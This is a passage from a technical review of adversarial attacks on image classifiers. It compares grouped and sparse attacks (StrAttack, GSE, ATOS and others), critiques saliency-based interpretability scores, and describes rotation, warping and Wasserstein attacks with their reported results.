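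Structured attacks can be expected to make larger L2 changes than C&W. C&W looks for the smallest L2 change that works, whatever its shape, so an attack that also constrains the shape can only find a smaller one if C&W's search stopped short of the minimum. A fairer test would hold both attacks to the same norm limit and compare their success rates and the number of pixels they change. Xu and colleagues did this once, with an L-infinity limit, on a robust model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. In that test, grouping the changes did not lower the success rate at ε = 0.3. StrAttack and the L-infinity version of C&W both succeeded on 10% of the images, but StrAttack changed 279 pixels and C&W 723.

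The count of changed values also somewhat overstates StrAttack's advantage over C&W. On ImageNet, the average size of a change (L1 divided by L0) is about a fifth of a brightness step for C&W and about three quarters of a step for StrAttack. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the picture would probably erase many of C&W's 263,140 changes.

To show that C&W depends on its many small changes, Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest ones until as many values remained as StrAttack uses. Only 6.7% of the C&W examples still fooled the network (they do not say on which dataset). This confirms the earlier point that tiny changes add up, but it does not compare the two attacks fairly, because StrAttack's refinement adjusts the changes it keeps and C&W had no chance to do the same. C&W's L0 version also adjusts the changes it keeps, so it would have been a better choice for this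 comparison, but Xu and colleagues did not include it.

### Counting groups instead of weighing them

Later attacks keep StrAttack's aim but replace its parts. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, penalise the number of changed values directly and cap every change at 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. A count is awkward to optimise, because the result can jump when its weight λ changes slightly. Their homotopy attack approaches the solution gradually:

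1. Start with λ so high that the best change is almost no change at all.
2. Lower λ by a factor and optimise again, starting from the previous solution.
3. Limit how many new values may change in each round. If the search gets stuck, push harder on the values that have already changed.
4. Stop as soon as the network gives the target label.

In the group version, the penalty counts the groups that contain any change, which alters the shrinkage rule. Leaving aside the cap, a group whose norm exceeds the cutoff stays at full size, and all others go to zero. With a cutoff of 1, the group (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) would keep its values, while StrAttack would reduce each to 0.32.

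The homotopy attack's headline gains are for the version that counts single values, which made 42.91% fewer changes than an earlier attack, GreedyFool, on CIFAR-10 and 75.03% fewer on ImageNet. The group version changed an average of 8.7 out of 423 groups on ImageNet, with 7,711 values changed and an L2 norm of 3.46. When Zhu and colleagues reran StrAttack with a similar largest change, it altered 55,410 values with an L2 norm of 1.14. The homotopy attack therefore changes about a seventh as many values, but has three times the L2 norm. It is also slow. The single-value version took nearly nine minutes per ImageNet picture, though StrAttack took 37 minutes.

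The next attack, FWnucl, by Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2023), changes the norm within each group. It treats each group as a matrix and uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For a given L2 norm, the nuclear norm is smallest for simple patterns, such as stripes, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. FWnucl uses the Frank-Wolfe method to search the set of perturbations whose nuclear norms, summed over the groups, stay within a fixed limit. Each step moves part of the way towards the point in this set that is best according to the gradient, so the search never leaves the set and needs no projection.

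A ball of fixed radius may contain no change that fools the network. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2023), in *GSE*, reran FWnucl with a radius of 5. It fooled ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, on 47.4% of pictures when any wrong label counted, and on 7.3% when the label had to match a random target. FWnucl's lower success rate than the other attacks partly reflects the set-up, because those attacks could increase the size of the change until they succeeded. But in a later rerun on a different ImageNet network, the researchers loosened the settings for every picture on which FWnucl failed, and it still succeeded on only 65.5%.

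### Regions that grow

StrAttack groups pixels using a fixed grid that doesn't depend on the picture. The homotopy attack uses superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. These follow the picture better than a grid does, but they are also fixed in advance. GSE ("group-wise sparse and explainable") has no predefined groups, and its regions grow from the first few pixels that change.

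In its first phase, GSE penalises the sum of the square roots of the changes. Four changes of 0.01 cost 0.4 under this penalty, while a single change of 0.04 costs only 0.2, so it favours few, large changes even more strongly than L1, which would charge 0.04 for both. Every pixel has its own penalty weight, and GSE adjusts the weights after each step:

1. Mark the pixels that have changed so far.
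2. Blur this map, so that pixels near a changed one get a value between 0 and 1.
3. Divide each nearby pixel's weight by one plus its blurred value, which makes it cheaper to change.
4. Leave the weights of distant pixels as they are or raise them.

A pixel with a blurred value of 0.5, for example, has its weight divided by 1.5 at each step, so after three steps the weight is 30% of its original value. Changes therefore spread outwards from where they began. The second phase keeps only the pixels whose weights have fallen below their starting values. It drops the square-root penalty and minimises the misclassification loss plus the L2 norm over those pixels alone, much as StrAttack's refinement does.

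GSE has no groups to count, so Sadiku and colleagues slide a small window over every position in the picture and count the positions where it contains a changed pixel. This measures all the attacks on the same scale, whatever groups they used. The table gives the average counts for random target labels, with FWnucl's success rate in brackets; GSE and StrAttack always succeeded.

| Network | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
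|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 262 | 534 | 564 (85.8%) |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 16,724 | 20,921 | 26,591 (7.3%) |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 4,571 | 13,349 | 7,427 (11.2%) |

The paper's abstract reports gains in group-wise sparsity of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is the reduction from StrAttack's 534 to GSE's 262. The ImageNet figure compares GSE with FWnucl on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where FWnucl succeeded on only about one in nine attempts, probably the easier ones. The single ImageNet figure also doesn't show how much the gain depends on the network. Against StrAttack, the only other attack that always succeeded, the gain is 66% on the transformer but 20% on ResNet50.

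GSE's advantage over the homotopy attack is mainly speed. In targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, GSE changed an average of 107 pixels in 2.6 clusters, and the homotopy attack changed 113 pixels in 4.3 clusters. The homotopy attack's changes had a slightly smaller L2 norm, but it took 754 seconds per image, while GSE took four.

### A smoothed count of overlapping windows

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, return to StrAttack's sliding mask but count the groups it forms. Their attack, ATOS, replaces the exact count with a smooth one, in which each group contributes

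1 − exp(−‖group‖₂² / 2σ²)

This is 0 for an unchanged group and approaches 1 as the group's norm grows well beyond σ. A group with a norm of 0.05 contributes about 0.001 when σ is 1, about 0.12 when σ is 0.1, and almost 1 when σ is 0.01. Like the homotopy attack, ATOS starts with an easy problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. It begins with a large σ, where the sum behaves like a squared L2 norm and is easy to minimise. It then lowers σ in stages, usually by half, until the sum is close to the true number of changed groups.

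The overlap between windows keeps the changes together. On CIFAR-10 the window is 4 × 4 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, so a single changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing the pixel next to it affects only four more windows, while changing a distant pixel affects another 16. The penalty therefore increases less when the attack extends a region than when it starts a new one, and no grid fixes where a region must begin and end.

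A separate term, a smooth approximation of the L-infinity norm, controls the size of the changes. Its gradient acts almost entirely on the largest changes, so the user does not have to choose an ε for each image. Finally, ATOS rounds the image to whole brightness levels, which removes changes too small for an image file to record.

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE without limiting the size of the changes. For the hardest target label on ResNet152, an ImageNet network, ATOS changed 1,957 pixels and touched 2,261 window positions, while GSE changed 2,953 pixels and touched 5,830. Here the window was 8 × 8 pixels, so the counts are not comparable with those in the table above. ATOS touched fewer window positions in all four ImageNet comparisons, but GSE changed fewer pixels in three of them.

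The paper's averages for ATOS on a small vision transformer look wrong because they are the same for pixels and for windows: 860 of each when any wrong label would do, and 2,644 of each for the hardest target. Even a compact square of 860 pixels touches about 1,300 windows of that size unless the edge of the picture cuts them off. GSE averaged 1,107 windows in the easier test, so ATOS's lead there may not be real. In the harder test GSE averaged 5,113, so ATOS would still lead after a similar correction.

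When the size of the changes matters too, ATOS does better than StrAttack, changing fewer pixels and changing them by less. On ResNet152 with any wrong label allowed, it changed 1,342 pixels with an average L-infinity norm of 0.026, against StrAttack's 9,324 pixels and 0.037. The newest method usually comes out ahead in these papers, but its inventors also ran the older methods and chose the measures. The improvement over StrAttack is probably real, since three separate groups found it by a wide margin in at least some of their tests. The ranking of the newer attacks is less certain.

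### Grouped changes need more pixels

Xu and colleagues describe the regions StrAttack finds as "minimally sufficient" for the attack. If that means the fewest pixels needed to fool the model, later results from ATOS and the homotopy attack contradict it. With no limit on size, a version of ATOS that treats each pixel as its own group fooled ResNet152 by changing an average of 98 pixels, while the grouped version changed 666. For the hardest target label, the figures were 396 and 1,957. On ImageNet, the homotopy attack changed 2,706 values when it counted single values and 7,711 when it counted groups.

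Most of the pixels in a grouped change are not needed for the error. Some are included because changing them adds little to the attack's penalty once their neighbours have changed. At best, the attack changes the fewest groups possible, and that number depends on the mask size, which the researchers choose. A region's outline therefore reflects the penalty as well as the network.

### How much structure comes from the norm alone

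Even without a group penalty, the choice of norm affects how concentrated a change is. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied this for p between 1 and 2. The effect follows from the first-order estimate of the loss. For p above 1, and ignoring the limits of the brightness scale, the change that raises the loss most for a given p-norm has

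size of change to a value ∝ |gradient at that value|^(1/(p − 1))

Suppose one value has twice the gradient of another. Under L2 the exponent is 1, so the first value moves twice as far. At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, and it moves four times as far. At p = 1.1 the exponent is 10, and it moves 1,024 times as far, so the second value hardly changes. As p approaches 1, the attack uses its budget on the value with the largest gradient until that value reaches black or white, then on the value with the next largest. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent approaches 0 and every value moves equally far.

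A low p therefore makes an attack sparse, but the formula doesn't include a value's neighbours. Any smoothness, meaning that nearby pixels change by similar amounts, comes from the pattern of the gradient. Sparsity and smoothness also tend to conflict, since an isolated dot is sparse but not smooth.

Duhme and colleagues measured the sparsity and smoothness of adversarial changes for nine networks and four image datasets. One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, depends on the ratio of L1 to L2 and runs from 0, when all values change equally, to 1, when only one value changes. They avoided L0 because it counts a negligible change the same as a large one. For smoothness, they blurred the change and measured how much it altered, since blurring has little effect on a smooth pattern. They also tested how well each pixel's neighbours predict it. Because ε values aren't comparable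 across different p, they set ε separately for each p, at the level that cut the network's accuracy to a third of its normal value.

They conclude that neither L1 nor L2 is usually the best choice. A p between 1.3 and 1.5 best balanced sparse and smooth changes, though the best value varied with the network and the dataset. These measurements roughly support the 1.5 used in an earlier method by Boreiko and others, who chose it by judging the pictures by eye. In the study by Sen and colleagues, a much higher p of 3 best matched when people notice a change, so no single p seems to both balance sparsity with smoothness and match human perception.

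On the Hoyer measure, calculated roughly from the averages in the earlier table, C&W scores about 0.44 on ImageNet and StrAttack about 0.72, while random Gaussian noise would score about 0.2. C&W, a plain L2 attack, is already more concentrated than noise because the network's gradient is uneven. StrAttack's group penalty raises the concentration considerably further, but the fivefold difference in L0 exaggerates the contrast.

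### A norm remains in the objective

All five attacks still measure the size of the change, but they add a further condition. StrAttack has a squared L2 term and an L-infinity limit, and its group penalty is also a norm, though not an Lp norm. The homotopy attack caps each value at 0.05, GSE minimises an L2 norm in its second phase, and ATOS can add its approximate L-infinity term. FWnucl searches a ball, although not an Lp ball.

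StrAttack's group penalty only affects which of the successful changes the attacker finds. An ordinary attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.075 could also make any StrAttack change of that norm, and a certificate for that budget covers grouped changes too. Grouped attacks of this kind therefore cannot reveal a kind of failure that lies outside the norm ball.

People may still notice a change with a small L-infinity norm. Heshmati and colleagues call almost all of their size-limited changes imperceptible because the average L-infinity norm stays below 0.03 when any wrong label will do and below 0.07 for the hardest targets. But 0.07 is about 18 brightness steps, more than participants in Sen and colleagues' study needed to notice some changes. Those participants noticed changes around a cat's eyes sooner than scattered ones, so an attack that concentrates its changes on an animal's head may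 be easier to see than scattered noise with the same norm.

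## Do region-confined perturbations explain the model's mistake?

The StrAttack, GSE and ATOS papers all claim that a change confined to a few regions is easier to interpret than a scattered one. Their main evidence is a score for how well the change lines up with a saliency map, along with a few pictures. This score can show only that a failure is located, which is the least demanding of the three senses of "interpretable", and it shows that only if a change placed without regard to the map would score lower.

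### Two saliency maps and one score

The adversarial saliency map rates each pixel value by what would happen if it rose slightly. Xu and colleagues use a version based on two logits, those of the true label and the target label. Let a be the rate at which the target's logit rises, and b the rate at which the true label's logit falls. The saliency of the value is a × b if neither is negative, and zero otherwise. (The original map considers all the other labels and not just the true one, which is slow when there are 1,000 of them.)

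The class activation map, or CAM, works on larger areas. Each unit in the last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. To compute the logit for "ostrich", the network averages each unit's grid, multiplies the average by that unit's weight for "ostrich", and adds up the results. The CAM skips the averaging and adds up the weighted responses at each position separately, which shows how much each part of the picture contributes to the logit. The resulting grid is coarser than the picture, so researchers enlarge it to fit.

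To compare a change with either map, Xu and colleagues choose a threshold and keep only the places where the map exceeds it. These places form a mask. The interpretability score is then

score = ‖change inside the mask‖₂ / ‖whole change‖₂

It is 1 if the whole change falls inside the mask and 0 if none of it does.

### What counts as a high score

A change that ignores the map can still score well. Suppose a change moves each of n values by the same amount c. Its L2 norm is c√n. A mask that covers a share m of the picture contains mn of the values, so the part of the change inside it has a norm of c√(mn), and the score, which is the ratio of the two norms, is √m. A mask covering 36% of the picture therefore gives 0.6, and one covering 10% gives 0.32. The square of the score is easier to interpret because it is the share of the change's squared norm that falls inside the mask.

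Concentrating a change at a random location doesn't raise its expected score. If the whole change sits in one small, randomly placed group, it has about a 36% chance of falling inside a mask that covers 36% of the image. It scores 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, so the average is about 0.36, well below the 0.6 for an evenly spread change. A grouped attack with a high average score must therefore hit the highlighted area more often than chance.

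### The scores that the papers report

On 500 ImageNet examples, using CAM to define the mask, Xu and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W. Squaring these scores gives the rough share of each attack's squared change that falls inside the mask, 59% for StrAttack and 42% for C&W. Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the mask. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), sets the threshold so that the mask covers 30% of the picture. An even spread would then score 0.55. If the earlier test used the same threshold, C&W put about 1.4 times as much of its squared change in the mask as an even spread would, and StrAttack about twice as much. If the mask instead covered 42% of the picture, C&W did no better than an even spread.

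StrAttack again scores higher than C&W when measured with the adversarial saliency map, but Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement seems "not significant". They respond that StrAttack achieves it while changing very few pixels. This shows that the attack is sparse, which they had already measured, but adds little evidence that the changes fall in more meaningful places.

Sadiku and colleagues used the adversarial saliency map on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with masks set at the 50th to the 90th percentile of the map's values. GSE scored higher than StrAttack and FWnucl, especially at the higher percentiles, and all three scored higher than two attacks that change scattered single pixels. The paper plots these results as curves, without a baseline for an evenly spread perturbation. That baseline would be 0.32 at the 90th percentile, but it is harder to determine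 at lower percentiles because the map is zero wherever a or b is negative. If more than half the values are zero, a mask at the 50th percentile covers less than half of the image.

Sparse-RS, one of the two single-pixel attacks, is a black-box method with no access to the gradients used to compute the map, so its lower score is unsurprising.

Heshmati and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found that ATOS scored higher than StrAttack on every dataset and network they tried. They state that a higher score "indicates a more explainable attack". The homotopy attack scored about the same as ATOS, although it forms its groups quite differently.

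### Why some agreement is built in

Attacks and saliency maps often start from the same calculation. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out that the gradient of a class score can be used to explain the current prediction, because its large entries mark the pixels that matter most, and also to attack it, because the gradient is the most effective direction in which to change the prediction.

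StrAttack and the adversarial saliency map overlap because both use the same two numbers, a and b. On a correctly classified picture, the true label is the highest-scoring class other than the target, so the first step on the C&W loss pushes each pixel value in proportion to a + b. The map multiplies a and b instead. The table shows three pixel values that the attack pushes equally.

| Effect of raising the value slightly | a | b | Saliency | Attack's first push |
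|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit rises by 3, true label's falls by 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5, upwards |
| Target's logit falls by 3, true label's rises by 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 5, downwards |
| Target's logit rises by 5, true label's stays the same | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5, upwards |

In the first row, the map and the attack agree because they use the same gradients. The second row shows a defect in the map. Lowering that value would help the attacker exactly as much as raising the first one, but the map measures only the effect of increases, so it assigns the second value zero. An attack can therefore lose points for effective changes.

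The score also favors sparse attacks, because a lower p concentrates the change on the values with the largest gradients. For example, if one value has a gradient of 2, three others have a gradient of 1, and the mask contains only the first, an L-infinity attack moves all four equally and scores 0.5. An L2 attack moves the first value twice as far as the others and scores √(4/7) ≈ 0.76. At p = 1.5, the first value moves four times as far as the others, and the score is √(16/19) ≈ 0.92. The scores differ even though all three attacks use the same information about the network.

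In their follow-up, Xu and colleagues scored four attacks on 5,000 examples, and the ranking fits this pattern. StrAttack, the sparsest, came first, and iterated FGSM, which changes every pixel, came last.

CAM doesn't use pixel gradients, so the overlap is less direct. But the true label's logit is the average of its CAM over all positions, so an attack that lowers the logit has to lower the map somewhere, and the map has the most room to fall where it is high. The follow-up also compares the changes with the target label's CAM on the attacked image. Agreement there is even weaker evidence, since the changes helped produce that map.

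Shared gradients can't explain everything, though, because StrAttack still came first when the follow-up repeated the test with RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the output responds. StrAttack's changes probably do fall on areas that the network relies on. Another possible explanation is that photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so both the attack's changes and the map's highlighted areas would fall there. A plain disc in the centre of every picture might also make a fairly good mask, but the StrAttack, GSE and ATOS papers don't compare their masks with one.

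Saliency maps have their own problems as an evaluation tool. Liu and colleagues describe explanations based on raw gradients as "usually unstable and noisy", partly because a gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the input. In their follow-up, Xu and colleagues themselves criticise the adversarial saliency map for treating each input value separately, although an attack changes many values at once and their effects interact. The GSE and ATOS papers still used the map for evaluation six years later.

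Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic test. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, erasing what it had learned, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Some widely used kinds hardly did, so they could not have been explaining what the network had learned. This doesn't discredit every saliency map, but a map should pass this test before anyone uses it to grade attacks. The StrAttack, GSE and ATOS papers report no such test.

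### Removing the change from one region at a time

The follow-up paper contains a better test of location, which needs no saliency map. Xu and colleagues divide the attacked picture into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, restore the original pixels in one square, and leave the rest of the change in place. They then record two numbers:

- how far the true label's logit recovers, which measures how much the change in that square was suppressing the right answer;
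- how far the target's logit drops, which measures how much the change was promoting the wrong one.

The change in a square is suppression-dominated if it suppresses the original label more than twice as much as it promotes the new one, promotion-dominated if the reverse is true, and balanced otherwise. In one C&W example, a network labels a Japanese spaniel a bullfrog. The changes on the spaniel's face mainly suppress "spaniel", while other changes mainly promote "bullfrog". In another example, the network labels a badger a computer, and most of the squares promote "computer".

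Across the 5,000 examples, the squares with the largest changes also tended to have the largest effects on the two logits, and this correlation was strongest for StrAttack. This is partly expected, because a penalty on size discourages large changes that have little effect. But the test establishes each square's causal effect, given the rest of the change, which overlap with a map cannot do.

This kind of explanation still leaves out what the network responds to in the square. It can show that a patch on the badger's flank raises the score for "computer", but not whether the cause is an edge, a colour or a texture that no person would associate with computers. It also works equally well on C&W's scattered changes, so it doesn't depend on the attack being structured.

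### Pictures that resemble the target

The evidence for interpretability in the recognisable sense consists of examples that the researchers selected. In the best known, StrAttack makes a network label an ostrich "unicycle", and Xu and colleagues write that the changed region matches the frame of a unicycle. In another, a network classifies a handwritten 4 as a 3, and the strongest changes fall on pixels that a 3 would occupy. In a third, a network classifies a goose as a sorrel horse after changes concentrated on the goose's head.

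The 4 is fairly convincing, because a digit has a known shape and the missing strokes are easy to identify. The unicycle is less convincing, because the change is shown as a heat map of 23 × 23 squares, and readers already have the word "unicycle" in mind when they look for a frame in it. With 1,000 possible labels and a few bright squares, at least one example would probably resemble its target by chance.

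Xu and colleagues also tried photographs that contain both the original object and the target, such as a pug and a street sign. To turn "pug" into "street sign", StrAttack suppressed the area that the network used to recognize the pug and promoted the area with the sign. This makes sense to a person, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that C&W did much the same, and the difference was that StrAttack changed fewer pixels.

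Sadiku and colleagues write that grouped changes fall on "semantically meaningful pixels" and so improve human interpretability. Heshmati and colleagues are more cautious. On ordinary networks, they find that the changes fall only partly on the object, and they conclude that their attack follows the network's view of the picture rather than being "meaningful to the human eye". Their illustration is a chickadee that a vision transformer labels "vacuum". (They make a stronger claim for robust models, where the changes can look like parts of the new object.)

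Researchers also disagree about which property makes an attack interpretable. Heshmati and colleagues argue that scattered single pixels don't form coherent regions and so can't identify a vulnerable area. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) instead emphasize changing few pixels. They say in the abstract that earlier sparse attacks failed to produce interpretable examples because of "poor sparsity". According to a poster for the paper, the new attack reveals two types of perturbation that help explain how adversarial examples mislead networks.

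ATOS fooled ResNet152 by changing about 98 scattered pixels. A list that short is easier to inspect, but it's hard to see what a person would learn from it.

### When a small region is enough

Defenders of these attacks can argue that if changing a small region is enough to cause an error, that is a fact about the model, whatever a saliency map shows. When any wrong label counted as success, GSE fooled ResNet50 by changing an average of 1,629 of the 89,401 pixels in an ImageNet picture, leaving the other 98% untouched. If such regions kept falling on a watermark or on the background, a developer would have good reason to examine those areas.

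Heshmati and colleagues used ATOS to attack a vision transformer, which processes a picture in square patches. Even the versions of ATOS that don't favour neighbouring pixels produced changes that followed the patches. Nothing in the attack's penalty favours that pattern, so it presumably comes from the network. The network's designers already knew about the patches, but someone who didn't could have learned of them from the attack.

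This argument seems right but limited, because a region that is enough to cause the mistake need not be the only one. On the same network and the same test, StrAttack changed 7,265 pixels, more than four times as many as GSE, and both attacks always succeeded. A picture may have dozens of regions that would each be enough, so the penalty may affect which of them an attack finds, as well as the region's outline. Researchers could check this by rerunning the attack with the first region excluded. If the second attack succeeds elsewhere with a change of similar size, the first region was not uniquely able to cause the mistake.

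The changes also seem to be specific to one network. When Sadiku and colleagues tested GSE's targeted examples on networks other than the one attacked, those networks chose the target label only 4% to 18% of the time. This fits the claim that an attack reveals something about a particular model, but makes it less likely that the changed region contains the features that make something look like an airship.

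### The missing control experiment

The evidence supports the located sense, though some of the agreement is built in. The only evidence for the recognisable sense is selected pictures, and the predictive sense is untested. The StrAttack, GSE and ATOS papers report no experiment in which people tried to explain or predict an error, and none of them compares its regions with randomly placed groups.

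The random comparison would be easy to run, because StrAttack's refinement step already optimises a change within a fixed set of pixels. Researchers could run that step on the same number of groups in random positions, once anywhere in the picture and once only on the main object. They would then compare how often each version succeeds, how large its change has to be, and how it scores on a map that uses no gradients. If random groups on the object did almost as well as the chosen ones, the chosen groups would show little more than where the object is, which a person can already see.

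People could then judge the same three sets of changes. They would see only an enlarged picture of each change and pick the target label from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. If they chose correctly more often for StrAttack's own groups than for the random ones, that would be evidence that its changes are recognisable. To test the predictive sense, participants would write down what they think caused the error, such as "thin crossed bars push the network towards unicycle", and then predict which new photographs the network will get wrong. Their predictions would need to be more accurate than those of people who had seen only the random groups.

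## How do attacks that move or recolour pixels work?

A grouped attack still chooses a separate change for every pixel value in its regions. Attacks that rotate, warp or recolour a picture instead apply a transformation to it, and the attacker searches over the numbers that define the transformation. How many numbers there are largely determines whether a person can say what went wrong. A rotation takes one number and can be described as "the dog is tilted by 20 degrees", but a transformation defined by two thousand numbers is too complex to describe in a sentence.

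| Attack | What the attacker sets | Numbers for a 32 × 32 colour picture |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One angle and two distances | 3 |
| Object pose | Three angles and a position in space | 6 |
| Colour function | A new colour for each point on a grid of colours | 3 per grid point |
| Warping | A displacement for each pixel | 2,048 |
| Moving brightness | The amount each value passes to each nearby position | Up to 76,800 |

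The main tests of these attacks date from 2017 to 2020 and used convolutional networks of that period, so the accuracy figures describe old models.

### Rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turn a picture by an angle θ and then shift it by δu and δv. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

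v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attack limits these three numbers rather than a norm. It can rotate the picture by at most 30° either way and shift it horizontally and vertically by at most about 10% of its width, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10. Black fills the empty space. A person would notice a 30° tilt but would still recognise the dog.

Engstrom and colleagues searched for harmful settings in three ways:

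- Gradient search starts from random settings and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss.
- "Worst of ten" tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Grid search tries five values for each shift and 31 angles, which makes 775 combinations.

The table gives the accuracy of standard models, with a single random setting for comparison.

| | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid search |
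|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random guess. This is surprising, since gradient search is the standard tool for norm-bounded attacks. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low peaks, and on MNIST also wide flat areas. Gradient search stops at the nearest peak and has no slope to follow where the loss is flat.

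The small number of settings probably makes this worse. An attack on 3,072 separate values that can't improve in one direction can usually improve in another, while an attack with three settings soon has no other direction to try. But with so few settings, a grid search can test every combination of the chosen values. There are 775 combinations here, whereas five options for each of 3,072 values would give 5^3,072. Grid search also needs only the network's answers, not access to its parameters.

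Ten random guesses work so well because some pictures fail at many settings. Engstrom and colleagues report that most pictures fail at only a few settings, but a significant fraction fail at 20% or more. If a picture fails at 20% of settings, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure.

Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, so the network might be failing because part of the object is missing. To rule this out, the researchers put a black border around every picture, wide enough that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the bordered pictures. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

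Each of these failures can be described exactly, as in "the network misreads this dog when someone turns it 17° and moves it two pixels to the left". A general rule is harder to state. The angles that fool the network on a given ImageNet photograph don't form one continuous range. The network may fail at one angle, succeed at a slightly larger one and fail again beyond that, so a rule such as "it fails beyond 15°" would often be wrong. It is safer to state failure rates. For example, turning CIFAR-10 pictures by random angles of up to 30° cuts the standard model's accuracy from 92.6% to 75.4%.

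### Smooth warping

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that warps a picture by giving each pixel its own displacement, (Δu, Δv). This displacement points to the place in the original where the new pixel gets its colour. That place usually falls between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels that gives nearer ones more weight. For instance, if the place is a quarter of a pixel to the right, the new value is three quarters of the original pixel plus one quarter of its right-hand neighbour. The weights vary smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to it.

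The attack minimises

misclassification loss + τ × flow penalty

where the loss is the one from the C&W attack and τ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The flow penalty replaces the norm. For each pair of neighbouring pixels p and q, it adds

√((Δu at p − Δu at q)² + (Δv at p − Δv at q)²)

The penalty is zero when two neighbouring pixels move together, so shifting the whole picture by ten pixels does not increase it, but moving one pixel away from its neighbours does. The penalty discourages tearing and crumpling but does not limit how far a pixel can move.

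Gradient search works well for this attack. Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates how the gradient changes, and succeeded on 99.6% of attempts against one CIFAR-10 network and 98.8% against another. Their attack adjusts 2,048 numbers, which fits the idea that gradient search struggles with rotation because rotation has so few numbers to adjust.

To test whether the warps look natural, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, an original beside its warped version, for two seconds, then asked them to choose the more realistic one. The workers picked the warped version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so people could probably spot the original very slightly more often than chance. But the workers judged only realism, and a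 smooth warp that turned a 4 into a 9 would look realistic too. Xiao and colleagues write that their warped digits clearly keep their class, but they don't report a test of this.

Xiao and colleagues also plotted the displacements as arrows. The arrows gather at the edges of objects, and in a photograph of a mountain bike nearly 90% of the movement fell on the bike, whichever wrong label the attack aimed for. They take this as a sign that edges matter for misleading the network. In the terms used earlier, the failure is located. However, much of this pattern follows from the method. A warp can alter a picture only where the colours vary, because in a patch of uniform sky each pixel takes its colour from an identical neighbour. Its useful displacements would therefore gather at edges and textures whatever the network relied on. The concentration of movement on the bike, rather than on other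 objects, is better evidence that the failure is located.

A warp may still have a short description, such as "the front wheel is slightly squashed". To check it, someone could apply only a simple squash to the wheel and see whether the network makes the same mistake. If it doesn't, the other displacements also matter, and the description omits part of the cause. Xiao and colleagues report no such check. A later attack, *STBA* (2024), estimates gradients from the network's outputs and warps only the high-frequency part of a picture, meaning its fine detail, so its displacements would probably be even harder to describe.

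### Moving brightness at a cost

A Wasserstein attack treats brightness as a material that the attacker may carry from pixel to pixel. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one picture into the other, where carrying an amount of brightness costs the amount multiplied by the distance. In symbols, if Π(i, j) is the amount carried from pixel i to pixel j, and C(i, j) is the distance between them, then

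Wasserstein distance = the smallest possible sum of Π(i, j) × C(i, j)

Suppose a row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 0, …) has one white pixel on black. Moving the white pixel one place or ten places to the right changes two values by 1 each, so in both cases L0 is 2, L2 is √2 and L-infinity is 1. The transport distance is 1 for the first move and 10 for the second, so it reflects how far the pixel moved, which no Lp norm can do.

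The transport distance can also be large when the norms are small. Suppose the attacker moves 8/255 of brightness from each of the 16 left pixels in a grey row of 32 to the pixel 16 places to its right. The L-infinity norm is only 0.03, but the transport distance is 16 × 16 × 8/255, or about 8, which is eight times the distance for moving the white pixel one place.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, scale each picture so that its brightness adds up to 1. A budget of 0.1 then allows the attacker to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two. They search with PGD, but projecting a picture back onto this budget requires finding a transport plan with an entry for every pair of pixels. To reduce the work, they let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 window around its pixel, which rules out the ten-place move in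 the example. They also add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread brightness over many destinations and makes an approximate answer quick to compute.

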